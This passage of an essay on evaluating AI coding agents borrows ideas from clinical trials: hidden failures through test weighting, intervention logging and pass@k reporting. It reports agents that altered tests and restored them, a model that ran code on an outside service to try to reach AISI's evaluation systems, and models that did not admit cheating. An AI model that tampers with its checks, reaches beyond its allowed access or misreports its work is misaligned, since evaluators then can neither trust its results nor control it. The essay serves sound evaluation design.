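weighted score = total weight of the tests that pass ÷ total weight of all tests

Weighting the tests makes exclusion possible again in a less obvious form. A test with a weight of zero disappears from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, as if someone had deleted it, and a very small weight has nearly the same effect. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore hide a failure while keeping every test on the list.

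It is simpler to decide before the agent starts which tests must pass, and to report their results separately. Clinical researchers do much the same when they report serious side effects alongside the main outcome instead of averaging the two. Readers still need the complete list to check that the login test ran at all, but a complete count is not enough to judge the work.

### A death can't be edited

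In the Anturane trial, nobody could list a dead patient as alive without falsifying a record, but people could change the cause of death or the patient's eligibility. An agent may be able to change the measurement itself, and it can do so temporarily, like the agents in *Truthgate* that altered a test and then restored it.

The agent may also act outside the project's files. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept looking for a way to complete it, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

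This objection would defeat the method if it had no answer, since a count of forged results is worthless. It ranks fairly low because there is a good answer. If the fixed case list, the tests and the record of results are all on a machine the agent can't reach, the evaluator is in roughly the same position as someone running a trial with a reliable death register. Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a substitute, because models in AISI's study didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind its published results, and to its knowledge none of those results were obtained by cheating.

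### A broken server isn't a side effect

Intention-to-treat analysis counts patients who stop treatment, which makes sense because stopping is often part of what happens when a doctor prescribes a drug. If evaluators applied the same rule literally to coding agents, they would also count failures caused by their own equipment against the agent.

Clinical trials also have events that wouldn't happen in routine practice, which Morgan and colleagues call "trial-specific" intercurrent events. For example, when lockdowns interrupted treatment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, patients missed doses for reasons that future patients wouldn't face. Morgan and colleagues recommend estimating what would have happened without such events, which an evaluator can do by rerunning the task. So the difference rules out only the crudest version of the rule.

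Deciding which events belong to the evaluation can be hard, though. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once because it had forgotten where certain credentials were stored. Kapoor and colleagues allow such help when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block software. Forgetting where credentials are stored looks more like the agent's own failure. Since there was only one run, the success rate could be reported as 0% or 100%, depending on how strictly the evaluator treats the intervention. Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting every intervention, which at least lets readers decide for themselves.

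### Runs can be repeated

Unlike someone running a clinical trial, an evaluator of coding agents can often rerun a task to replace a missing outcome with a real one. This difference weakens the comparison the least, and in some ways it gives the evaluator an advantage.

Because an agent's runs are easy to repeat, someone can also keep only the best attempt. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five tries (1 − 0.9⁵). The Future of Life Institute notes that developers report such "pass@5" results in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is reasonable if an attacker could also try five times and recognise the attempt that worked, but the relevant figure for a customer who runs the agent once is 10%.

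Evaluators can keep most of the benefit by setting the number of attempts in advance and reporting every one. Kapoor and colleagues defend one-off demonstrations as an early warning of what agents may soon do routinely, and also recommend publishing the success rate for a given budget where feasible. A developer who makes 500 attempts and publishes only the one that worked shows that the task is possible but omits the other 499 attempts.
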